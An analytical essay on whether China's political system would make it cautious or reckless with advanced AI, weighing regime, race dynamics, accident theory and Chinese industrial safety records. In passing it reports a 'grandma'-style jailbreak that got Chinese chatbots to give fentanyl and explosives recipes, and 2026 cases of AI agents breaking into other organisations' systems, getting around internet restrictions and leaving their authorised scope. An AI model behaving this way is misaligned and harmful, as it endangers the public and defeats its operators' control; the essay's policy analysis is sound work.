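"China wants to control AI" can mean three things. It can mean content control, which in China is mainly keeping chatbots within the party's political limits. It can mean control of companies, which is deciding who may build a model, who may invest in it and whether a project goes ahead. Or it can mean control of a system's behaviour, which is the ability to keep it within its authorised tasks and stop it promptly when it strays. Tegmark's argument is about behaviour, but most of the evidence that Beijing is good at control concerns content and companies.

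A state's experience of controlling speech and companies can help it control how AI models behave. To enforce its content rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, set up a compulsory register of algorithms, which it later adapted for generative AI. Companies filed 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 the year before. Singer and Sheehan point out that work on the register taught regulators what information to ask companies for and which interventions were technically feasible. The CAC could use the existing system to test whether a model tries to evade monitoring. If a model failed the test, the state could easily make the company stop.

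But censors and safety engineers look for different faults. The CAC's audits focus on politically sensitive questions, and a model can answer all of them acceptably and still delete files its user told it to leave alone. Auditing a chatbot just before its public release is also of little use if the dangerous behaviour occurs earlier, during training or the company's internal use.

Content control may not even cover dangerous speech. In late 2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which researches Chinese media and tests Chinese AI models, reported that his group had easily got DeepSeek-R1 to explain how to make fentanyl, anthrax and several explosives. The group used a trick similar to the old "grandma" one, in which a user asks the chatbot to tell a dangerous recipe as a grandmother's bedtime story. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max also gave detailed recipes. OpenAI had closed the loophole long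 before and terminated the group's accounts after a single attempt. These informal tests covered misuse, not loss of control, but they are a reason not to assume that a closely regulated model is safe.

Control of companies can backfire as well. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, provincial officials reportedly began screening its potential investors, and some of its employees reportedly had to surrender their passports. The authorities also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. These measures keep secrets in the country, but they also cut engineers off from foreign colleagues who could tell them about failures. Singer and Sheehan add that Chinese companies, which used to have wide latitude over frontier safety, may now hesitate to depart from what the party seems to want. Companies that would have been stricter than the party might decide not to be, and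 managers who know that the state can ruin them have another reason to hide faults.

### Whether fear for party rule would limit AI

Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at Trivium China, rejects Tegmark's prediction. She told CNBC that she "would not count on China to limit its own AI capabilities" out of fear for party rule, because similar predictions about the internet had all proved false. She expects China to try to dominate AGI while building a system of technical and legal restrictions on what AGI may do inside the country.

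The internet is a good precedent for the party's confidence. Many outsiders thought the party couldn't control it, yet the party adopted and censored it. But the internet had no aims of its own. The threat was that citizens would use it to inform and organise one another, and the party could answer that with filters and arrests. Tegmark could reply that the same methods wouldn't work on a system more capable than the people supervising it. Schaefer's forecast is about what the party's leaders think, so his reply is sound if they agree with him about AGI. If they think they can control AGI as they controlled the internet, they will do what she predicts.

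Singer and Sheehan give a more detailed reason for doubt. They argue that China's leaders loosen AI rules and treat technology as a source of growth when they feel technologically weak, and tighten control when they feel strong.

| Period | How Beijing saw Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growing at about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, little regulation |
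| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States or ahead in key areas | Rebound to 8.4% growth in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, first rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after the release of ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment of 21.3% by June 2023 | Looser rules on generative AI |
| From early 2025 | Competitive again, after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak | Some new controls alongside a drive to spread AI |

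The third period fits Tegmark's argument least well. The April 2023 draft would have required a standard of truthfulness that developers effectively could not meet. Chinese scholars objected in public, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the government gave way on many points. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan summed up the new mood in the title of an article: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Content control had been the party's first priority in governing AI, yet the party gave up some of that control when it thought China was behind. It would probably be at least as flexible about a danger that no government has yet experienced.

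Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may have relaxed about chatbots partly because a chatbot speaks to one person at a time. A forbidden remark about Tiananmen to a single user doesn't threaten the party as a viral post would. On that reading, the party responds in proportion to each threat to its power, so it could be relaxed about chatbots and still be ruthless about a system that might escape its control. This supports Tegmark's argument only if the party can recognise such a system in advance, which is much harder than judging the effect of a remark that has already appeared on a screen.

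Since early 2025 the two influences in the cycle have pointed in opposite directions for the first time. Confidence in Chinese AI favours more control, while the weak economy favours less. Singer and Sheehan therefore don't predict which will be stronger. Their cycle doesn't show that caution is bound to come or to fail, though it does suggest that any caution may be temporary.

### Beijing, the provinces and the companies

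Tegmark treats "China" as a single actor with one interest, although the people who build and install AI systems have their own careers and budgets. Colville argues that the goals of companies and provincial governments often override safety. Local officials flouted environmental rules to promote growth in the 1990s and 2000s, and during the zero-Covid campaign they ignored basic safety protocols, sometimes with fatal results.

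Beijing has given local officials similar reasons to hurry with AI. Its plan aims for 70% penetration of AI into the economy and society within two years, according to Colville, and the Carnegie Endowment describes a target of 90% across large parts of the economy within five. Provinces add their own targets, such as Liaoning's goal of an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. In 2025, local governments and state-owned companies, many of them deep in debt, rushed to install DeepSeek's models, partly to show the leadership that they were keeping up.

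Colville's example of where this leads is Hello, a bike-sharing company that moved into autonomous vehicles in June 2025 and announced plans for 70,000 of them by 2027. Within about six months, one of its test cars had run over two pedestrians in a city in Hunan province, although China already had safety standards for such vehicles and a co-founder had called safety a priority. An industry insider told a Chinese news outlet that the company couldn't have collected enough road data in that time. The case shows a familiar pattern of a company rushing to meet ambitious targets even though safety rules exist, but one accident doesn't show that Chinese self-driving cars are more dangerous than others.

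This objection is much stronger for the use of AI than for its development. Thousands of hospitals, factories and local offices can install a model, and Beijing can't watch all of them, just as it couldn't watch every mine. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and the state already watches those closely. Provincial officials screened DeepSeek's investors, so local government can also help Beijing exercise control.

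Even the few leading companies may not share the central government's caution, if it has any. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) noted that Alibaba, one of the country's largest technology companies, has publicly embraced both AGI and superintelligence, and Beijing evidently didn't prevent it from doing so. People often contrast China's interest in practical uses of AI with America's pursuit of AGI, as the host of Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) did. Tegmark could take this as a sign that Beijing is holding back, but a government might also favour practical uses because it is short of advanced chips or wants quick economic returns.

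### Power as a temptation

A ruler who wants control might also want powerful AI as a means of getting it. Chinese authorities were deploying AI surveillance widely before 2020, and facial recognition became a central tool of social control. Officials first saw recommendation algorithms as a threat to the party line, but the algorithms could also strengthen it. A leader who has seen earlier AI systems make his rule more secure may well expect the next one to do the same.

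Tegmark argues that tool AI, which he defines as AI that people can control, can give a government nearly everything it wants, so it has no need to take the last, fatal step. But it is hard to know which step that is. One reader of his essay complained that his definition only renamed the problem, and another pointed out that a controllable tool could help someone build an uncontrollable system. In the same discussion, Tegmark argued that standards should require companies to prove their products safe, as aircraft manufacturers must. That would work if anyone knew how to produce the proof. Without it, a ruler would have increasingly useful models and no clear sign of where to stop.

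Chernobyl suggests that a ruler's interest in survival may do little by itself to prevent a disaster. The accident badly damaged the Soviet leadership, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, later called it perhaps the real cause of the Soviet Union's collapse. Soviet leaders therefore had a strong reason to prevent it, but they failed. Chernobyl is an imperfect counterexample, because before 1986 they had little reason to think that a power station could endanger the state, whereas prominent scientists have been warning governments about AI for years. But it does show that a reason for caution doesn't help if the ruler is unaware of it or if the subordinates running the equipment don't share it.

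### What Xi said in 2026

Tegmark's first premise looks stronger now than when he wrote, because Xi Jinping has repeatedly said in public that AI must stay under human control. His fullest statement is in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), the official text of his address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

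In the same speech he called AI a "rare, historic opportunity", encouraged open source, and said he wanted AI to gallop "with both speed and stability". His specific promises were 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, centres for cooperation on AI applications with six international groupings, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. None of these promises would slow down a Chinese developer, and a dangerous model is harder to withdraw once it is open source.

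Xi repeated the point at the White House on 24 September, saying that the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep the development of AI under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) cites an American official who thought the remark reflected growing concern in China. But Donald Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. If Trump was right about China's position, Xi was not asking for limits in private.

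They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's report, describes an agreement on "minimum guardrails", which is stronger than Xi's published wording. The most specific claim came from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported. Such an agreement would restrict how armies use AI but not what companies may train.

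Xi's phrase doesn't specify which humans should be in control, how to test whether they are, or what should happen to a model that fails. A party that censored its chatbots and supervised its companies could claim to meet that standard already. Colville suspects that talk of safety also helps China sell its AI abroad, and he cites an official commentary that lists winning international trust among the purposes of one Chinese safety framework.

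The statements still shouldn't be dismissed as foreign policy, because Xi had also told a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, that AI could bring unprecedented risks, and he had no foreign audience to impress there. A leader's words can influence officials in China even without a law behind them. Singer and Sheehan describe "AI Plus", the campaign to spread AI through the economy, as less a specific policy than a rallying cry that helps officials throughout the system to mobilise resources. "Human control" could become a similar slogan. But an official who wants credit for AI Plus has a target to meet and can count the factories and hospitals that have adopted AI. He has no comparable way to show that he kept a model under control. Stronger evidence of caution would be a decision in which China gave something up, such as blocking a leading company's most profitable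 model because its engineers couldn't show that they could stop it.

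## The case that the race and the technology matter more than the regime

Drexel and Tegmark disagree about whether authoritarian rule makes a country careless or cautious with AI, but both base their answers on what its rulers and officials want. Other analysts put more weight on the technology and the race to build it. They argue that some technologies cause accidents no matter who runs them, and that developers who are afraid of losing a race will cut corners whether they answer to shareholders, voters or a party.

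### Normal accidents

Four things went wrong at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them. Together, the four failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators made things worse by following their training, and over half of the core melted.

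The American sociologist Charles Perrow concluded that some systems will eventually have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are common. *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia entry on the theory, names two properties that make a system vulnerable. Interactive complexity means that its parts can affect one another in ways that the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't readily understand. Tight coupling means that one step follows another quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it.

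Nuclear plants, chemical plants and space missions are both complex and tightly coupled. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so people can understand why it fails. Good management can't fully protect systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, partly because they need fast orders from the top and, at the same time, people on the spot who can work out what is happening. The closing passage of Perrow's book, which CAIDA's *normal accidents* reproduces, traces the problem to systems rather than to individual errors "or even political ideologies".

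Perrow didn't think Chernobyl was a normal accident, so his theory of normal accidents doesn't directly answer people who blame the disaster on communism. He grouped it with the chemical leak at Bhopal in India and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, as disasters in which designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. He also thought that avoidable accidents were far more common than normal ones.

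The larger the share of accidents that are normal in Perrow's sense, the less the regime can matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-run industry has ten accidents and that a badly governed country has twice as many of the avoidable kind. The badly governed country has 19 accidents if one of the ten was normal, but only 11 if nine were. Perrow's theory therefore supports the third view only if AI accidents are mostly normal.

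The causes he gives for avoidable accidents are not peculiar to dictatorships either. They are pressure to produce, investigators with an interest in blaming the operators, and companies that leave the public to bear the harm from the risks they take. His examples are largely American and commercial. Self-serving investigations may well be more common in a country with no free press, but they happen in other countries too.

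### Where a frontier model with tools belongs

Frontier models are clearly complex. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, concludes from one of this year's incidents that autonomous agents can behave in ways no human would have expected. Many copies of a model also share the same weights, so a fault in one copy is present in all of them. Perrow lists shared connections of this kind among the signs of complexity.

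How tightly a language model is coupled depends on what it can control. A person can read a chatbot's bad advice and ignore it, so the commentary *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control* treated language models as complex but loosely coupled until OpenAI let them connect to other software through plug-ins. An agent with tools can write a command, run it and act on the result within seconds. The security company DomainTools, in *Cybersecurity Reading List* (2026), calls systems of such agents "relatively tightly-coupled". Both are commentators' quick judgements rather than measurements, but they seem right.

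Perrow counted the availability of alternative methods as a sign of loose coupling, because it gives operators a way to recover. An AI agent has many alternative methods, so it meets this criterion, but it may use them to get around a barrier its operators set up to stop it.

An operator can also loosen the coupling by making a person approve each command, delaying risky actions or keeping the model off the internet. Air traffic controllers did something similar when they separated aircraft more widely. The same weights can therefore be part of a fairly forgiving system in one organisation and a dangerous one in another, so managers and the governments that supervise them have more influence than Perrow's theory at first suggests.

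*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the think tank FAI, applied Perrow's term "normal accident" to the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. The term fits in the loose sense that complex systems fail. Perrow's strict sense requires that nobody did anything seriously wrong, which FAI doesn't try to show.

### Organisations that rarely fail

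A rival school began at Berkeley in the mid-1980s, as one of its founders recalls in Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. Its members studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few disasters. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), wrote that they assumed organisations "properly designed and managed" can make up for human weakness. Their main cases were two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, power grids and firefighting teams. They credited these organisations' success to agreement that safety matters as much as performance, a culture that combines central and local authority, learning from near misses, and plenty of backups.

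If high reliability theorists are right, an accident record is a better guide than Perrow's theory implies, because it reflects habits that some organisations have and others lack. But Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that the cases those theorists chose were never complex and tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart, and aircraft carrier crews know almost everything technical about what they are doing. The space shuttle is a harder test. It had just over 4,000 critical components, and at any time NASA had more than 3,000 waivers in force that let it fly with problems it hadn't fully resolved. A frontier model is more like the shuttle than the carrier, since its developers don't fully understand it either.

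Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic. The only engineering remedy he considered was adding backups, which make a system more complex. In 1966 a piece of metal added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design or loosen the coupling. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this approach to AI and argues that many attempts at AI safety confuse safety with making the product work better.

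This middle position seems the most convincing of the three, but it depends on operators being willing to give up some speed or usefulness. An aircraft carrier can easily cancel flights in bad weather during peacetime, but it may not be able to in war. Before the shuttle *Columbia* was lost, NASA gave shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to a launch deadline. An AI company in any country can face much the same pressure when it thinks a rival is about to overtake it.

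### A model of the race

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy all complex life. His calculations were wrong, but some worry persisted until the first test in 1945. The United States went ahead with the test. It had built the bomb partly because it feared that Nazi Germany was building one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) begins with this case of a democracy taking an extraordinary risk. The paper, a working draft for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, then sets out a mathematical model of such races.

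Two states compete to be the first to use a technology successfully. In every round each state either waits or uses some version of it. The model has these variables:

- Knowledge, *K*, runs from 1 to 3. In each round a state has a chance α of moving up a level. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without risk.
- Capability, *C*, is the power of the version a state uses, from 0 (it waits) up to its own *K*.
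- The risk of disaster is δ₀ if a state below level 3 uses the most powerful version it can build, and a smaller δ₁ if it holds back by one level.
- The chance that an attempt achieves nothing is σ₁ for a level 1 version and a smaller σ₂ for a level 2 version.
- Enmity, *e*, is how bad it is to lose, between 0 and 1. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*. In a disaster both get −1.

Stafford and colleagues compare an uneven race, with the leader at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, with a level race in which both have reached 2. Which race is more dangerous depends on *e*(1 − σ₁), which is enmity multiplied by the chance that a basic version settles the race one way or another. The uneven race is more dangerous if this product is above a certain threshold, and the level race is more dangerous if it is below. If the product is no more than 2δ₁, both states wait until they have mastered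 the technology and the risk is zero. The proof covers only some values of the other variables, but the pattern also appeared more widely in their numerical tests.

For example, one of their charts uses δ₀ = 0.11, δ₁ = 0.01 and σ₂ = 0.75. If we also assume that σ₁ = 0.86 and that learning is too slow to make much difference before the race ends, the leader can use a basic version carefully, with a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of disaster per attempt. The laggard has only the basic version and barely understands it, so each of its attempts has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of disaster. For both states, the other 86% of attempts do nothing, and they try again.

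If only the leader tries, the chance that the race ends in disaster is 1/14. If both try, each is equally likely to be the one that ends the race, so the chance of disaster is the average of 1/14 and 11/14, which is 3/7.

| Situation | Disaster | Leader wins | Laggard wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard waits | 7% | 93% | 0% |
| Laggard gambles | 43% | 46% | 11% |
| Laggard has caught up, both are careful | 7% | 46% | 46% |

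The laggard gambles when *e* is above about 0.77 and waits when it is lower. At *e* = 0.9, waiting is worth −0.91 to the laggard and gambling is worth −0.85. At *e* = 0.5, waiting is worth −0.54 and gambling is worth −0.66.

None of the model's variables represents a form of government, so two democracies that dreaded losing would behave exactly like two dictatorships that did. But the regime could still affect the variables' values. A ruler who expected to lose office if defeated would have a higher *e*, and a laboratory where nobody dared to report faults would have a higher δ₀. The model clarifies what someone who blames the regime needs to show, but it can't determine how large those effects are.

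It also shows that better engineering can make a disaster more likely. In another example, with low enmity, both states always use their most powerful versions of the technology if the risk of doing so is below about 17%, and both hold back if it is above 20%. Cutting that risk from 21% to 16% would therefore increase the overall chance of disaster, because both states would stop holding back.

### Whether the side slightly behind takes the most risk

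The model supports Drexel and Withers's claim about states that are slightly behind, but only if the laggard hates losing and has a reasonable chance of winning by gambling. If the basic version in the example were weaker, so that the laggard won 1% of its attempts instead of 3%, the laggard would wait even at *e* = 0.9. Stafford and colleagues compare such a laggard to a runner so far behind that cheating wouldn't help.

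Using a related model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but drastically reduce safety to win when they learn they are close. Races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead produces a large advantage. These results differ from those of the other model, in which near-equal rivals are careful under some conditions. The assumptions about how much a small lead is worth, and whether a safer version can still win, therefore matter more than the fact that one state is behind.

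*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some experimental evidence. It paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step. Unsafe moved a player forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

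The finding in the paper's title, that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, was exploratory. The researchers reported it after their preregistered hypotheses had failed. Among 338 participants, the effect of position was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The opponent's last move was a much more reliable predictor, and players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a serious AI accident could hurt everyone.

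The claim about laggards is therefore a reasonable hypothesis with little support. The experiment better supports the idea that recklessness by one competitor encourages it in others. If that holds for states and companies, an American developer that cuts corners makes its Chinese rivals more likely to do so, and vice versa.

### Ending the race at home

An authoritarian government could order its leading companies to merge their AI projects, which would at least stop them from racing one another. China's treatment of Alibaba and Ant Group suggests that its government has the power to do this. If rivalry makes developers careless, that power may be an advantage, one the race argument tends to overlook. Stafford and colleagues suspect that more competitors make a race more dangerous, because each has less hope of winning with technology that is both safe and effective.

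But merging a country's AI projects wouldn't end its race with other countries, and might make it worse. Pooling chips and engineers could turn a hopeless laggard into a capable one, which under the model is when it would start to gamble. A single project would also have no domestic rivals to notice its mistakes. Democracies can combine their projects too, as the United States did to build the atomic bomb, though forcing today's AI companies to merge in peacetime would be much harder.

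### American decisions in 2026

Democratic practice has never been a fixed standard, though comparisons with authoritarian states often treat it as one. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster in democratic Japan, Perrow (2011) wrote about failed regulation and ignored warnings. His American examples included the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, and the 2010 Massey Energy coal mine disaster, which killed 29.

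The American standard for AI changed several times in 2026. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it dropped that promise and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This policy is close to the race model, since the company's caution depends on its position relative to competitors.

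Yet both leading American companies did pause that summer, after their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused most other work with its most capable models after an agent got around internet restrictions. Reuters then reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. Companies can evidently pause without a binding pledge, but they also decide for themselves when the danger has passed.

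The US federal government has left most of this to the companies. On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. He vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. On 4 October, he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

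In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that talk of a race with China loosens American safety thresholds. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that autocracies and armies set risk limits mainly to preserve the regime, while democracies also considered harm to individuals. He wanted engineers to estimate the risks and elected institutions to decide which to accept. Even during the nuclear arms race, he proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to about 100 per million people a year.

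Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now use the race to justify setting their own safety limits, and that the United States is thereby adopting the autocratic approach it warns against. They show more convincingly that nobody has agreed a safety limit for AI than that the race is the reason, since companies also have commercial motives for haste. Anthropic's policy change supports them, because it made a safety commitment depend openly on competition. If they are right, people who warn about authoritarian carelessness could help to lower American safety standards towards those of authoritarian states.

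Defenders of the democratic record can reply that all of this happened in public. Journalists reported the broken promise, a senator opened an investigation of OpenAI, and former employees of AI companies testified before the New York City Council. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. A Chinese company might also pause, but its critics would have far less freedom to ask why it needed to or whether it restarted too soon. Neither Perrow's theory nor the race model removes this difference between regimes.

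This corrective works after something has gone wrong, though, and it can be slow. FAI compares this summer's attack with the Morris worm, which a graduate student released in 1988 and which disabled about a tenth of the internet. The United States announced a national emergency response team within five weeks, but the team started with four part-time workers, and an international network of such teams took until about 2005 to build. FAI doubts that there will be as much time to respond to AI agents.

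## Which industry and which operator frontier AI resembles

If the technology matters more than the regime, the same regime should have very different safety records in different industries, as China does. In 2002 nearly 7,000 people died in its coal mines, yet its airlines went from August 2010 to March 2022 without a fatal crash. A forecast of Chinese AI accidents based on the mines would therefore be much worse than one based on the airlines, which would have China doing about as well as any other country.

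Suppose, with invented numbers, that one observer takes coal as the reference class and sees an 80% chance that China's practice is worse than a democracy's, while another takes airlines and sees a 40% chance. Using the 40% chance of transfer from the earlier example, the first ends up at 62% and the second at 46%, so only the first thinks China's practice is more likely than not to be worse.

### China's record by industry

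Coal has the most detailed figures. *Characteristics of coal resources in China and statistical analysis and preventive measures* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that deaths per million tonnes mined fell from 5.07 in 2001 to 0.044 in 2021. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* gives a preliminary figure of 0.045 for 2025, down 23.7% from the year before. That implies a rate of about 0.059 in 2024, so the rate rose between 2021 and 2024 before falling again, but it remains about 99% below its 2001 level.

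Outsiders can check only part of this. *Correlational analysis of occupational accidents and the safety policies* explains that the government publishes details of accidents that kill three or more people but only yearly totals for the rest. Those smaller accidents caused 783 (55%) of the 1,433 deaths that Zhang and colleagues counted for 2017 to 2021. Local officials also have a motive to undercount, because in 2004 China gave them safety targets known as "death ceilings". The American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), an interview with the economist Raymond Fisman, describes these targets. Fisman and a co-author found that reported deaths clustered suspiciously just below the ceilings.

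A gas explosion that killed 82 people at the Liushenyu mine in Shanxi province in May 2026 showed how much a mine operator can hide. The official log listed 124 workers underground when there were 247, according to The Straits Times' *Hidden tunnels, fake doors*. The company kept one set of plans for inspectors and another for itself, and its workers hid tunnels behind doors disguised as rock. Coal from those tunnels never entered the production figures, and a single death there could have gone unrecorded just as easily.

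Still, falsification can't account for most of the improvement. Even if the true rate in 2025 was ten times the official one, it was 91% below the official rate for 2001, and officials had reasons to undercount then too. But a low average, or several years without a large accident, is a poor guide to the risk of one. Zhang and colleagues found no accident with more than 30 deaths between 2017 and 2021, but the Liushenyu explosion alone killed as many people as the 2025 rate would imply for 1.8 billion tonnes of coal, nearly five months of production at the pace of June 2026. People who worry about an AI catastrophe are worried about rare, large events of this kind.

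China's chemical industry has had two notorious disasters since 2015. In August of that year, illegally stored chemicals exploded at a warehouse in the port of Tianjin and killed 173 people, including eight whose bodies were never found. In March 2019, an explosion at a chemical plant in Xiangshui, Jiangsu province, killed 78 people after managers had illegally stored waste that could ignite by itself for years. The official death tolls are probably close to the truth, because neither explosion could be hidden and central investigators took over both cases. But two disasters in such a large industry don't establish an accident rate, so they can't show whether a Chinese chemical plant is more dangerous than one elsewhere.

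China's civil nuclear reactors have a much better record. The country has generated nuclear power since 1991 and now has about 60 reactors. The government reports that none has had an event above level 1 on the international scale, which runs to 7, but each country rates its own events, so the reliability of that claim depends on the regulator. Damaged fuel at the Taishan plant became public in 2021 after Framatome, a French company that had helped build the plant, asked the American government for permission to share technical help. Chinese officials called the damage normal and said that no radiation had leaked, but the operator later shut the reactor down for repairs. A large release of radiation would be hard to conceal from other countries, so the claim that there has never been one is believable, but the claim about minor events is harder to verify.

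Chinese airlines had several fatal crashes in the 1990s and then became very safe. The exception is China Eastern Flight 5735, which dived into a hillside in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. In May 2026 American investigators released flight recorder data showing that someone had moved both engines' fuel switches to cutoff at 29,000 feet, according to AsiaOne's *US report China Eastern jet fuel supply was off*. Experts interviewed for The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Data suggest struggle in cockpit before deadly China Eastern plane crash* (2026) thought that a pilot had crashed the aircraft on purpose and that someone in the cockpit had fought for the controls, although one called the evidence of a struggle inconclusive.

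China has never published a final report on the China Eastern crash. Censors removed discussion of it in the days afterward, and the aviation regulator later refused a request for information, citing national security, according to AirlineGeeks' *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security Concerns*. Democracies can also be slow. The Straits Times' *Probe into fatal China Eastern plane crash* reports that the final report on the 2025 Air India crash, where suspicion has also fallen on a pilot, was still unpublished in May. But India had released a preliminary report that described the fuel switches. And when a Germanwings co-pilot flew an airliner into a French mountain in 2015, a prosecutor told the public within two days.

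The China Eastern case affects the three predictions about AI differently. American investigators found no safety problem with the aircraft, and a deliberate crash hardly counts against Chinese maintenance or air traffic control, so the aviation record still supports a favorable forecast about AI accidents. It supports an unfavorable forecast about disclosure, because the Chinese government won't explain why the plane crashed.

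Biological work is the hardest to judge. In the summer of 2019, a vaccine factory in Lanzhou used out-of-date disinfectant, and its exhaust carried live *Brucella* bacteria into the surrounding area. More than 10,000 people eventually tested positive for brucellosis, a disease that can cause lasting fever and joint pain. The city did not publish a large count (3,245) until September 2020, more than a year after the leak. Nobody has a reliable list of leaks from Chinese laboratories and vaccine plants, so we can't tell how common such leaks are.

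Democracies have had comparable failures in the same industries. A toxic gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people in 1984. An American company owned just over half of the firm that ran the plant. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 followed years of what researchers called "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" in Japan's nuclear industry (quoted in Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). For more than ten years, the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah sent out live anthrax that its staff believed they had killed, and laboratories in all 50 states received some. The army found out in 2015 because a private laboratory grew it.

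These three cases show that organisations that faced elections, courts and a free press have still failed to control chemicals, reactors and germs. The cases are as selective as Drexel and Kelley's list, so they can't establish that democracies are equally dangerous.

### What separates the safe industries from the dangerous ones

The table compares the Chinese industries on six features that might explain the differences. The figure for coal mines comes from *Multi-dimensional safety risk assessment on coal mines under the profitability dilemma*, and the other entries are rough judgements. The last two rows place frontier AI on the same scale.

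| Industry in China | Operators | Ownership | Central attention | Foreign inspection or peer review | Dependence on foreign suppliers | Public visibility of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mines | 4,495 mines in 2020 | State and private | High, highest after disasters | Almost none | Low | High for explosions, low for single deaths |
| Chemicals | Many thousands of firms | Mixed, many private | Uneven, high after disasters | Little | Low to moderate | High for explosions, low for slow leaks |
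| Civil reactors | A few groups | State | Constant | Regular | High at first, now lower | Low for small faults, high for large releases |
| Airlines | Several dozen | Mostly state | Constant | Regular | High | High for crashes, low for their causes |
| Biological laboratories and vaccine plants | Unknown | Mostly state | High for the most dangerous laboratories | No treaty requires it | Moderate | Low until people fall ill |
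| Frontier AI, private developers | At least seven | Private | High, mainly for content and growth | Outsiders can test released models | High for advanced chips | Mixed |
| Frontier AI, single state project | One | State | Very high | Probably none | High, unless Chinese chips suffice | Very low |

Airlines and reactors have the best records. In both industries, a small number of mostly state-owned operators work under constant supervision from Beijing, and foreigners also check their work. The International Atomic Energy Agency and an association of nuclear operators send experts to Chinese plants, and the United Nations' aviation body audits national regulators. An airline that neglected safety could lose its right to land abroad.

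The table has more features than industries to test them on, so sharing features with the safe industries does not establish that frontier AI will be safe. Both safe industries have few operators, state ownership and foreign review, and it is impossible to tell from these cases which of the three made them safe. Coal mining became much safer with thousands of mines and hardly any foreign involvement, which suggests that sustained pressure from Beijing can improve safety considerably when inspectors know what to look for.

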